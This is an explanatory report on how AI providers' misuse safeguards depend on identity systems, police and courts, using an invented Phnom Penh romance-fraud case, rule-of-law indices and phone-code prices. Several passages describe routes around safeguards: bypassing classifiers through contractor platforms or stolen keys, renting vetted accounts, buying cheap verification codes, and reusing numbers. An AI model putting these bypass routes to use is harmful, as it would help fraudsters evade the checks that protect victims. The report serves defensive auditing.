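# AI Misuse Safeguards Where Identity Systems, Police and Courts Are Weak

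## How identity checks, bans, referrals and the law are meant to stop AI misuse

A provider is a company, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) or Anthropic (which makes Claude), that offers AI models as a service over the internet to customers around the world. Some customers use the models to defraud people, break into computers or plan violence. A provider can monitor its users and cut them off. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines.

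Providers work against misuse partly through the model itself, which they train to refuse harmful requests, and partly through measures that aim at the user:

- A know-your-customer check (KYC), a practice that comes from banking, is a check of who a customer is, and sometimes of what the customer intends to do, before or during access to a service.
- An account ban is a provider's withdrawal of access from a user, usually with steps to stop the same person returning.
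- A law-enforcement referral is a provider's own report to police or another authority about a user. An answer to a police request is something else, because there the police already have a case and want records for it.
- Legal deterrence is the drop in offending that comes from fear of legal punishment. No provider runs it, but most of them count on it, often without writing that down.

Identity checks, bans, referrals and the law all depend, to different degrees, on enforcement infrastructure, meaning the identity systems, police, courts and cross-border arrangements needed to impose consequences on an offender once an offence is detected. Providers own none of this infrastructure and can do little to repair it.

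### An invented fraud, from sign-up to sentence

Suppose a man in Phnom Penh, Cambodia, opens an account with an AI provider in San Francisco. He has the chatbot write affectionate messages in fluent English, which he sends to a widow in Auckland, New Zealand. After two months he persuades her to put $40,000 into an investment site that he controls.

At sign-up, a provider may ask only for an email address, a phone number and a payment card. A stricter provider asks for an identity document and a photograph of the customer's face. This stricter check works only if a state issued the document to one real person and a foreign company can confirm this. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document.

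The next safeguard is detection, which the provider can do without the state. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which automated systems such as classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and blocklists flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then read it in context. Fraud is hard to catch this way because a scammer's love letter is not suspicious in itself. OpenAI makes a similar point about violence, that a single message can look harmless when the pattern across many conversations does not. The provider also can't see the bank transfer, so it may never learn whether the victim paid.

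The provider now knows that one account has written the same love letter to thirty women, but it does not yet know who is behind the account. It has a phone number, a card number and the network address the man connected from, but if he used other people's, they lead to those people instead. Identifying him takes either a sound identity check at sign-up or help from a phone company, a bank, or a police force that can compel such companies to help.

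An AI company can ban a user without waiting for the police or courts. OpenAI may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts, and take steps to detect and stop new ones. It can disable the account within minutes of deciding to, but the other two steps require it to recognise the same person under another name, which is hard where identity systems are weak.

After the ban, the provider decides whether to tell the police, and often it does not. In a post about violence, OpenAI writes that most of its enforcement actions, including bans for violence, stay between the company and the user, and that it notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The post sets no threshold for fraud. The loss of a widow's savings in the Auckland case hardly fits that wording, so under this criterion the case would probably end with the ban.

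If the provider does refer the case, it needs a receiving authority, meaning the police force or agency that must decide whether to act on the referral. For child sexual abuse material, the obvious place to send a report is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit that collects such reports and passes them on to police. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. Fraud has no worldwide equivalent. The provider could refer a fraud case to the FBI, the New Zealand police or the Cambodian police, and each could reasonably answer that the case belongs to one of the others.

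If investigators take the case, they need time, people who can read server logs, and legal power to get records from the provider, the bank and the phone company, which are in at least two countries. Only the Cambodian police can arrest the man in Phnom Penh. A prosecutor then needs an offence in law that fits what he did, evidence from San Francisco in a form the court will admit, and a statement from a woman in Auckland. The alternative is extradition, the formal handing over of a suspect to another state, which usually requires a treaty and a government willing to use it. A conviction punishes one man, and it deters others in his trade only if they hear of it and believe the same could happen to them.

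### What a provider can do alone

A ban can cut off a user's access to a service the same evening, but the arrest that would stop him may come perhaps a year later. In between, he can open a second account, move to a competitor or download an open-weight model. Criminologists call it displacement when offenders move to another account, service, country or method after one is closed to them.

A safeguard is self-contained if it works without identity systems, police or courts, and enforcement-dependent if its effect depends wholly or partly on such infrastructure outside the provider. A model's refusal of a harmful request is self-contained, since it has the same effect in Phnom Penh as in Copenhagen. Bans, identity checks, referrals and the law depend on enforcement to different degrees. A provider can cut off an account by itself, but keeping the owner from returning depends partly on outside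 infrastructure. An identity check on its own makes a new account slower and more expensive to open and leaves a record, but the record threatens the offender only if police can use it to find them. A referral has no effect until the authority that receives it acts. Legal deterrence depends entirely on the state, although providers contribute a little with each case they report.

Providers can ban accounts without outside help, and they do so on a large scale. Anthropic alone banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. A ban closes an account, but whether it also stops the person using it depends on the steps that follow, so a large number of bans doesn't necessarily mean a large number of offenders stopped.

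### Where the offender, the victim and the provider are

Three countries matter in the invented case, and each has something the others lack. People often ask whether a provider should trust the police "in the user's country", but that question covers only one of the three.

The man is in Phnom Penh, where only Cambodian police can arrest him and the value of his documents depends on Cambodia's identity system. But nobody in Cambodia suffered the loss, and no local voters are complaining. The victim and the bank record are in New Zealand, whose police have every reason to pursue the case but no powers in Cambodia. The provider and its records are in the United States, and American law governs what the provider may hand over and to whom.

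The case would be different if the same man lived in Auckland and wrote to a widow in Phnom Penh. A capable police force could reach him but might never hear of him, because her complaint would have to start at a police station in Cambodia. Good policing where the offender lives is not enough if the victim has nobody to report to. A strong legal system in the provider's country does not make up for weak ones where the offender and victim live, though it may be the only system the provider's lawyers know well. The provider may also be wrong about where the man is, since it infers his location from a network address that he can disguise.

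### Four conditions behind the phrase "weak enforcement"

A threat model is a written account of who might misuse a service, how, and what would stop them. In a threat model, "weak enforcement" in a country can mean four different things, and a remedy for one may be useless or dangerous for another. The case of a provider's referral reaching a detective in the offender's city illustrates the differences.

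She may want to take the case but lack the means to work on it. Nobody in her unit can read the logs, there is no money for translation, and three hundred files are ahead of this one. When the problem is capacity, a provider can help by sending a short, complete file in her language and finding out whether the country has a specialised cybercrime unit, though it should still expect to wait.

A police investigator may have the skills and budget to pursue a case but not act on the file because the fraud ring pays her commander. Better evidence doesn't help when a police force is unwilling to act or is controlled by criminals. A more detailed file may do harm, because the ring could obtain it and learn the victim's name and how the provider caught the account. The sensible course is to keep the file from that force, take it to authorities in the victim's country or others outside the ring's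 reach, and plan the other safeguards as if no one will be arrested.

Even an honest, well-equipped detective may have no law under which to charge a suspect. This is less of a problem for ordinary fraud, which is a crime almost everywhere, than for newer conduct, such as making sexual images of real adults with AI. A country may also have no rule for admitting a foreign company's records, or no extradition treaty with the place where the victim lives. Legislators and diplomats have to close these gaps, because police training and funding can't. Until they do, the provider can only look for another offence or another country with jurisdiction.

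The last possibility is that the police act immediately but abuse their power. They may beat a confession out of the suspect or arrest whoever shares his flat. Once they learn that the provider answers their letters, they may ask it about a journalist. A referral to such police can cause harm because they act on it. The provider should therefore send them as little as it can, sometimes nothing, and reconsider whether to keep the identity documents it has collected, since the police may demand those too.

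Police can become more effective while courts become less fair. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation's *2026 Ibrahim Index of African Governance* (2026) found that law enforcement was its only rule-of-law indicator to improve across Africa over the past decade, and it places that progress in "coup countries". The impartiality of the judicial system fell furthest. A provider that checked only whether police act on reports would have counted this as an improvement.

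### Comparing police and courts by country

The best-known comparison of legal systems is the Rule of Law Index from the World Justice Project, a research organisation. The *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025* (2025) draws on answers from more than 215,000 members of the public and over 4,100 responses from legal practitioners and scholars in 143 countries and jurisdictions. It scores each country from 0 to 1 on the basis of eight factors and 44 sub-factors. Scores for the countries in the invented case differ widely: New Zealand had 0.83 (5th), the United States 0.68 (27th) and Cambodia 0.31 (141st). According to the World Justice Project's *Global Press Release 2026* (2026), released with the latest edition on October 21, declines in the rule of law outnumbered improvements for the ninth year running, by 62% to 38%.

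The overall score is the least useful number in the index for someone who designs safeguards. Türkiye, Russia and Nigeria ranked next to one another in 2025, all at 0.41, but it would be odd to treat a referral to the police as the same act in all three countries. Small changes in rank mean even less. *Thailand Slips to 80th in Global Rule of Law Index* (Tomas, 2026) reported Thailand's fall to 80th in the 2026 edition. It had been 77th, and in 2025 all eight countries from 76th to 83rd had the same rounded score of 0.50.

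The factors are more helpful, because they pull apart some of the four conditions. Under criminal justice the index has separate sub-factors for whether investigation is effective, whether the system is free of corruption and whether it respects the rights of the accused. Those correspond roughly to capacity, capture and abuse. Another sub-factor covers bribe-taking by police and the influence of criminal organisations over them. The ranks of three countries in the 2025 edition, where 1 is best of 143, show how unevenly the factors can fall:

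| Factor | United States | Ghana | Kenya |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 27 | 63 | 102 |
| Constraints on government powers | 36 | 30 | 99 |
| Absence of corruption | 24 | 103 | 137 |
| Fundamental rights | 42 | 65 | 91 |
| Order and security | 35 | 74 | 128 |
| Criminal justice | 37 | 71 | 87 |

The World Justice Project (2025) ranked Ghana above the United States on constraints on government powers but 103rd on corruption, so a provider with a case there might worry more about a bribe than about an unchecked state. It ranked Kenya 87th on criminal justice, fifty places better than on corruption. In other countries, these problems occur together. Indonesia's lowest scores in the 2026 edition were for criminal justice, absence of corruption and fundamental rights (Uli, 2026, *Indonesia sees rule of law weaken under Prabowo*).

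Still, the index measures perceptions and experiences of a legal system in general, mostly those of people who live under it. None of its 44 sub-factors covers cybercrime units, the reliability of identity documents, extradition, or how police handle referrals from foreign companies. The index hardly reflects the missing legal basis. A national score also averages over places that may have little in common, so it cannot rule out a competent fraud squad in the capital of a badly ranked country or a captured police station in a well-ranked one. A provider can use the index to identify referrals that need a closer look, but needs other information to decide where to send them.

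Weak enforcement is hard to treat as a problem of poor countries only. The World Justice Project ranked the United States 37th on criminal justice, and 35th among the 51 countries in its income group. The country came 112th of 143 on whether people can reach and afford the civil courts, where a fraud victim might sue to get money back, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *U.S. drops to 112th out of 143 countries* (2025). Even New Zealand, which fell to seventh in 2026, declined on criminal justice and fundamental rights, according to LawFuel's *New Zealand Slips in Global Rule of Law Rankings* (2026). Honest, lawful and well-trained local police may still have nobody free to spend six months on one foreign fraud.

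## Finding the enforcement assumptions in a safeguard plan

In a safeguard plan, a provider lists its measures against misuse and argues that they are enough. Such a plan can depend on the police without mentioning them. Statements like "we remove bad actors" and "we report serious threats" can sound complete to someone who lives where removed users usually stay off the service and the authorities usually act on reports. A reviewer can find these assumptions by taking the measures one at a time and imagining that no institution outside the company works.

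### The procedure

1. List every measure, and every route to the model on which it operates: the consumer app, the programming interface (API) through which developers connect their own software, resellers, staff, contractors. Add legal deterrence, even if nobody wrote it into the plan.
2. Write one sentence on how each measure stops harm. "We ban the account" is not enough. "The ban stops him because he can't open another account this month" is a claim that somebody can check.
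3. Ask what is left of the measure if nobody can confirm who the user is, then if no police force responds, then if no court convicts.
4. Mark the measure self-contained if the answers change nothing, partly dependent if some of its effect survives, and fully dependent if none does.

The questions in step 3 need separate answers because a country can have a sound population register and a police force that works for the fraud ring. They also need answers for the victim's country as well as the offender's. For a typical provider the result looks something like this:

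| Measure | No identity confirmed | No police respond | No court convicts | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals and blocking classifiers | No change | No change | No change | Self-contained |
| Paying outsiders to find weaknesses, then fixing them | No change | No change | No change | Self-contained |
| Account ban | The account closes, but its owner can return under another name | The owner is free to keep trying | The owner is free to keep trying | Partly dependent |
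| Identity check at sign-up | Some cost and delay remain | The record leads to no arrest | The record leads to no penalty | Partly dependent |
| Vetting for trusted access | The provider must refuse the applicant or guess | Screening remains, fear of arrest goes | Screening remains, fear of punishment goes | Partly dependent |
| Law-enforcement referral | Police must identify the suspect themselves | No effect | Police may still interrupt the offence | Fully dependent |
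| Legal deterrence | Offenders expect to stay unknown | Little or no effect | Little or no effect | Fully dependent |

A ban that delays a fraudster by ten minutes and one that delays him by a month can both be marked "partly dependent", so the reviewer should also record what effect remains without enforcement, in time or money if possible. Any later estimate of residual risk (the misuse or harm left after all safeguards have acted) will need that number.

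A plan that includes identity checks or vetting should also state whether the provider admits or rejects applicants whose identity it can't confirm. Engineers call admitting them failing open and rejecting them failing closed. Which way a check fails is its most important detail in a country with weak records, where failing closed is safe but shuts out honest applicants, and failing open lets them in but stops hardly anyone.

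### Anthropic's plan for catastrophic misuse

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. For each threshold of AI capability, it sets out Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. One threshold is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic plans to rely on classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from those classifiers, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards), bug bounties, threat intelligence and security against theft of the model. Nearly all of these measures are self-contained, but the exemptions are partly dependent because somebody has to establish who the trusted users are.

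Anthropic's plan for this threshold doesn't mention police, courts or deterrence, and it doesn't vary the credit it gives a measure by country. Anthropic may have decided to give the police no credit, which would be the cautious choice, or it may not have considered the question. An auditor should record "not stated" and ask the company. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, does encourage policymakers to tailor its recommendations to their jurisdiction's "capacity and authority". But that advice concerns how states should regulate AI developers, not how much protection a ban provides in Cambodia.

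In the policy's recommendation to the industry, Anthropic wants each developer to make a strong argument that its products will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to take restrictions on what the model does "and/or measures for quickly detecting and acting on Usage Policy violations". The "or" means a developer could base its argument on detection and bans alone. Anthropic does require a strong case that the measures are hard to get around by jailbreaking (using prompts that bypass a model's safeguards). It has no similar requirement that returning be hard for banned users, which is at least as important for a developer that relies on bans.

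For novel weapons, which could be worse than known ones, Anthropic also plans to give policymakers recommendations on early detection and response. The effect of these recommendations depends entirely on what governments do with them.

According to Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, the classifiers check inputs and outputs in real time. The company had given lower priority to offline monitoring, a slower review of past conversations, because it hadn't found the results actionable enough. The report lists enforcement of the usage policy, which would include bans, among the baseline protections for weaker models, but doesn't estimate how much enforcement achieves.

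Anthropic counts vetting as a safeguard. Its 2024 plan for these protections described the vetting of partners as a "compensating control" for cases where it adjusts the normal safeguards, according to Anthropic's published history of the policy. By February 2026 the company had allowed up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers at one large life sciences company and a few hundred for other users. It was also willing to serve any number of authorised people with US Secret or Top Secret clearance, on isolated government networks. Such a clearance is about as strong as an identity check gets, because a state has investigated the person, keeps checking and can prosecute. But it depends on the most complete kind of enforcement infrastructure, and a virologist in Phnom Penh has no way to apply for one.

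Another enforcement assumption may lie outside the list of safeguards. In the same Risk Report, Anthropic ranked chemical weapons below biological ones partly because a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach catastrophic scale, "providing detection opportunities before catastrophic thresholds are reached". Anthropic doesn't specify who would detect these attacks. The company itself might, from the attacker's conversations, but if the argument relies on police, it is weaker wherever nobody properly investigates the first small attack. A reviewer who audited only the safeguards would miss this argument, even though it lowers the estimated risk as a safeguard would.

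### What happened when the classifiers were off

Step 1 covers every route to the model because of cases like one Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The blocking classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms contractors use to give feedback on Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Roughly 50,000 people had access. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so reviewers saw nothing.

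That left vetting, which was done by outside vendors, not Anthropic. Many of them had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. The company's safeguard against biological misuse was self-contained on paper, but on this route it depended on whatever background checks a contractor's employer chose to run.

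No serious harm seems to have resulted. Anthropic had a model read every message people sent on the platforms in those eleven months, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Still, Anthropic raised its February risk rating from very low to low and conceded that its earlier report had not considered these platforms.

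The blogger thezvi (2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if someone claims to have beaten the classifiers, there is a good chance that they went around them without needing a jailbreak. The same is true in any audit of this kind. Contractors, resellers and holders of stolen keys all bypass the classifiers, so a provider must again rely on identity checks to stop them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

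In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks of this type. The elements they share include capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities, including biological and chemical ones, that create new risks of severe harm. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also addresses severe risks from highly capable models. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, its misuse thresholds cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

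A capability threshold determines when a model needs stronger safeguards. The company makes assumptions about enforcement later, when it argues that a particular set of safeguards is good enough for a particular release. An auditor should therefore read the framework together with the release documents and identify the measure whose failure would invalidate that argument. If that measure is a classifier, weak courts abroad matter little, but a list of approved customers works only if someone can verify them.

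Cyber misuse is likely to produce the second answer more often. A security tester and an intruder can ask for the same exploit in the same words, and the difference is who owns the computer, so a provider has reason to look at the person as well as the request. This matters now because OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model.

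### Does any of this matter for catastrophic misuse?

A developer could fairly object that the audit has found little. Frameworks for catastrophic misuse rest mainly on refusals and classifiers, and a classifier can block instructions for growing a pathogen without help from a court. Relying on punishment wouldn't make sense anyway, because someone who intends to die in an attack has little reason to fear a prison sentence, and a conviction after a pandemic comes too late to prevent the harm.

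This objection is mostly right for biological weapons, and Anthropic's documents support it. A reviewer with one week should spend most of it on how well the classifiers work. The safeguards still depend on enforcement in the exemptions and forgotten routes, where fewer people have access but can get more information from the model.

The objection doesn't apply to ordinary crime. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. Even serious cybercrime can fall outside the policy, and thezvi found it odd that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report does not treat cyberattacks as a core threat. The policy's thresholds don't cover romance fraud, so the widow in Auckland depends on detection, then on a ban, and then on the police. A company can publish a plan for pandemics that barely relies on outside enforcement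 while running one for fraud that relies on it heavily, and a reviewer who has read only the pandemic plan will misjudge both.

### Counting a referral as a prevented harm

Providers know how many reports they send but seldom know what came of them, so they may be tempted to use the number sent in place of the outcome figures they need.

Of the child-safety reports that Anthropic sent to NCMEC, the American clearing house, in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares an upload's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images nobody has catalogued yet, and 193 concerned such things as grooming, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. The published figures don't include investigations, arrests or rescued children, and Anthropic doesn't present them as a count of harms prevented. Some of the reports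 may have mattered enormously, but a planner who records the total as "incidents stopped" is claiming a result that the figures don't establish.

The same caution applies to case studies. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams and fraud, and says that the company shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". Anthropic can vouch for the disruptions because it carried them out, but sharing intelligence with authorities only refers a case to them.

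A plan should record separately whether the provider sent each referral, whether the authority confirmed receipt, whether the authority opened a case, and whether anyone took action that interrupted the offender. Only the last of these reduces harm. If the provider doesn't know whether a step happened, it should leave that entry blank and give the referral no credit in the risk estimate. Blanks may look bad to the provider's board, but they are accurate and show which authorities the provider needs to contact.

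### Testing with the wrong users

Suppose a provider hires 500 people in the United States, Germany and Japan to test its identity check and bans. Each has one passport, one long-held phone number and a bank card in their own name. The provider bans them and asks them to try to regain access. Most give up within an hour, and the team reports that its bans work.

The team partly measured the effect of the German population register. The testers had no second identity available, and they were law-abiding people who would not have bought one. Some of the effect credited to the ban came from deterrence. The result is almost no evidence of how well the ban would work in a town where a shop sells phone cards already registered to strangers.

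Test results for self-contained safeguards apply better to places with weak enforcement, provided that they are used only to judge what was tested. Anthropic's bug bounty programme pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful requests) and has averaged more than 100 active hackers a month since May 2025. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement, work from approved accounts and try to get answers to eight forbidden biology questions. This is a sensible way to test a classifier, but it can't show whether a banned user can return, because every participant starts with an account that Anthropic has approved.

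Real offenders may have to bypass access controls before they can use the model. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic described five cases of possible biological misuse in which users "circumvented controls" that block certain regions. A tester with a valid account in a permitted country skips that stage, so the test does not cover it.

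In a better trial, the provider would recruit people in several countries with weak identity registers, give each a small budget, ban them, and record how long they take to return and how much they spend. The provider would have to keep them within local law, so it would supply sample forgeries rather than send anyone to buy a passport. It should report the results by country, because an average across all testers would hide the places where a new identity costs very little.

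## What identity checks stop where documents and phone numbers are cheap

The cost of a new identity to an offender depends on what the provider asks for. AI providers use five kinds of check, alone or together, and each relies on something outside the provider.

| Check | What a pass shows | Whose record or word it relies on | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code sent to a phone | Somebody could read a text sent to that number | The phone company's | Who read it |
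| Payment card | The card issuer approved a charge | The bank's or other issuer's | Whether the user is the cardholder |
| Identity document with live selfie | A live face fits the photograph on a document that looks genuine | The issuing government's | Whether the government issued it honestly, and who uses the account afterwards |
| Vetting of an organisation | The organisation exists and has a plausible reason to want access | Company registers and the organisation itself | What each employee does with the access |
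| Hardware security key | The person logging in holds a device registered to the account | The key manufacturer's | Who that person is |

A selfie check shows only that a face matches a document. If a clerk took a bribe to issue a real passport in a false name, the buyer's face will match it. Someone with a genuine identity card can also pass the check one day and sell the account the next, and the provider can't tell from the original selfie who is using the account after the sale.

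Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes identity proofing, which connects a real person to an account, from the hardware key, which protects that account at later logins. A thief who tricks the owner out of a password still can't get in without the key, but the key doesn't identify the person using it, so the owner can share the account by handing it over.

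Fake cards and documents cost an attacker far more than phone codes, which sell for cents. *SoK* (2023), a survey of ways to verify online users, roughly estimates from American prices that a fake credit card costs $25 to $300, and that a fake identity document costs $200 if it only has to pass inspection at a counter. The attacker in its scenario also pays each recruit $4,000 a month, and these wages add up to far more than the forgeries. Most of the cost of beating a selfie check may therefore be paying a willing person, which costs much less where a stranger will lend his face for a day's pay.

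### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic asks only some Claude users for an identity document. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, a request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. Persona, an identity-checking company, then asks for a physical government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. It accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, but not photocopies, screenshots, digital licences or temporary paper documents. The process usually takes less than five minutes.

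Refusing copies of identity documents makes sense, because a scan of a passport is easier to steal than the passport. But Anthropic doesn't say that anyone asks the issuing government whether the document is real. Without that step, how reliable the check is depends on how honest the passport office is, even though every user goes through the same five-minute process.

Persona holds the document and the selfie, and Anthropic promises not to share identity data with anyone else unless valid legal process requires it. Read literally, that promise rules out attaching a user's passport details to a voluntary police referral. If the man in Phnom Penh had passed the check, Anthropic would not share his name until an authority formally demanded it.

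OpenAI generally lets people open an account and use ChatGPT without giving a phone number. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, the company requires developers to enter a code sent to their phone to get their first API key, and may ask the same of people who use Codex, its coding agent, in the desktop app.

In 2025, OpenAI introduced Verified Organization, a document check for developers who want to use its most advanced models. According to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*, someone must present a government document from a country where OpenAI offers its API, and one document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. The document belongs to a person, not the organisation, and the same person could vouch for about four organisations a year.

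OpenAI's strictest checks are for trusted access, where a provider gives vetted users capabilities it withholds from ordinary accounts. Its scheme for security researchers, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers. OpenAI says members of the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, get fewer refusals on security work from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but need the higher tier, Daybreak Red, to get fewer from Astra.

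An individual applicant needs a paid plan, stricter login settings, at least one hardware key and a successful identity check. Persona also runs this check, which Biometric Update says consists of a government document, know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to get a hardware key or lose access. It doesn't offer the scheme in every region, so in some places no one can get access.

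After OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, it withdrew Daybreak Blue from the affected accounts and invited their owners to reapply. Any provider that relies on an identity check should be able to do the same, which requires recording which check each user passed and when.

Organisations apply to Daybreak by a separate route. OpenAI reviews the organisation, which has a list of approved users and switches on access for particular projects. For the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also approves the internet addresses the organisation connects from. OpenAI therefore knows who the organisation is but largely relies on it to know its own staff.

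Knowing who its approved intermediaries are does not protect a provider once they rent out their accounts. In articles collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Horwitz describes an experiment in which he placed ads on Facebook and Instagram asking whether people wanted a 10% return every week. He bought access through advertising agencies, some of which Meta, the owner of both platforms, listed as vetted partners. He told the agencies that he did not intend to follow Meta's rules, and each still agreed to rent him an account for a sign-up fee of $30 or less plus commission. The ads appeared in the feeds of more than 20,000 people.

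The idea of controlling AI by checking customers predates these schemes. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to identify customers who buy enough to train a frontier model. Such customers are few and large. AI providers now check users of finished models, who are far more numerous and often have little more than a phone number to show.

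### The price of a phone code in five countries

The best data on the cost of passing an identity check are for phone verification codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) covers the market in codes for fake accounts across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. Sellers keep large stocks of phone numbers, receive the code a platform sends and pass it to the buyer.

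The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes a price index called the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. The researchers identified seventeen sellers, concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic, and used four at a time to calculate prices. A script collects each seller's price and stock for every combination of country and platform, and the average gives more weight to offers with more stock. The published prices cover July 2024 to July 2025. The last two columns below multiply these prices for two buyers.

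| Country of the number | Average price of a code | 10,000 accounts | One new account a week for a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 | $256 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 | $168 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 | $14 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 | $5 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 | $4 |

The price difference between Russia and Japan would matter to a spammer who needs 10,000 accounts, but not to the man in Phnom Penh. He took $40,000 from one widow, and less than 1% of that would buy him a new account every week for a year, even at the Japanese price. Requiring a phone code can make bulk abuse more expensive, but it is close to useless against someone who needs only a few accounts and earns a lot from each.

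The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID to buy one. This is plausible, but the countries differ in many other ways, and we can't tell from the comparison how much of the $4.93 comes from the ID rule and how much from the card.

Prices also vary by platform. A code for Facebook, Instagram or X costs about 8 to 10 cents on average worldwide, while one for WhatsApp costs $1.02 and one for Telegram 89 cents. On those two apps, other users can see the number and so the country it comes from. The team found that prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram in the 30 days before 61 national elections, probably because people running influence campaigns needed local numbers. It found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can post about another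 without most users noticing.

An AI service is more like Facebook in this respect, because someone who receives a love letter written with a chatbot cannot see the phone number used to open the chatbot account. An offender can therefore buy a number from the cheapest country that the provider accepts. A planner should use that country's price, not the average or the price where the victim lives. If a ten-cent British number opens the same account, the $4.93 price in Japan gives no protection. A provider can make this harder by comparing the number's country with other signals, such as the network address, though an offender can disguise that too.

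The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the cloud infrastructure providers it covers. Users can compare a platform's prices and stock by country, so OpenAI's staff could see whether a change in their phone check made codes more expensive. But the price matters mainly for API keys and Codex, because ChatGPT accounts generally don't need a phone number, and it doesn't indicate what it would cost to get through Persona.

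The index measures what sellers charge for a code, which differs from the cost of a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. Suppose both charged 26 cents and gave no refunds. A successful verification would cost $1.24 from the first and 29 cents from the second. Much of the difference came from the type of number, because many platforms block the virtual numbers that businesses buy in bulk, whereas a number on an ordinary SIM card looks like any other customer's. A provider can block virtual numbers without help from any state.

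An account may also not last long after the code arrives. WhatsApp told Reuters that it screens users with "technical and behavioral signals" as well as phone numbers (*Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*). Samuel Woolley, an academic who reviewed the paper, thought it used a sound method to measure the cost of getting past the code. *Your Code is 0000*, a study of disposable phone numbers, had already found in 2023 that online services had no effective protection against them, and that Google, Facebook, banks and governments were all sending codes to such numbers.

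### When one number opens several accounts

OpenAI allows the same phone number to pass its check up to three times, according to its *How many times can I use the same phone number*. This is convenient for a freelancer with a few accounts, but it also lets an attacker buy fewer phone numbers for the same number of accounts.

*Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much an attacker can save by using one phone number for several accounts. In its simplest model, a phone number costs K and can support up to m accounts, and each account has a further cost c that can't be shared, such as setup time. If every account needs its own number, g accounts cost g × (K + c). If accounts can share numbers, the attacker needs only g/m numbers, rounded up, and the total cost is K × ⌈g/m⌉ + g × c.

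If a phone number costs $3, each account costs another 10 cents, and each number can be used for up to three accounts, then 30 accounts cost $93 with a separate number for each but only $33 with shared numbers. A provider that assumed every account needed its own number would overestimate the attacker's cost by a factor of 2.8. In this version of the calculation, that factor can never exceed the number of accounts allowed per phone number, which is three here. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that such estimates were 1.6 to 4.3 times too high.

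They also found that a low enough limit on sharing restores the full price without charging an honest person with one account any more, whereas making the resource more expensive can hurt honest users more than attackers. The same idea applies to documents, but the model only covers accounts that exist at the same time, and a rule like OpenAI's 90 days allows the same document to be used again later. If the first organisation has been banned by then, a provider should want the document to stay blocked.

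However, a company's limit on how often a phone number can be used applies only to its own services. Dek points out that a single SIM card can receive codes for hundreds of platforms, so sellers recover its cost from codes for popular apps and then profit from all the others. OpenAI's limit therefore can't stop sellers from earning money from the same number elsewhere.

### SIM registration and crime

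ID rules may help to make Japanese numbers expensive, but GSMA, the association of mobile operators, sees no empirical evidence that mandatory SIM registration directly reduces crime. Some 160 governments require registration of prepaid cards, according to GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs*. GSMA also warns that strict rules can create a black market in stolen or fraudulently registered cards.

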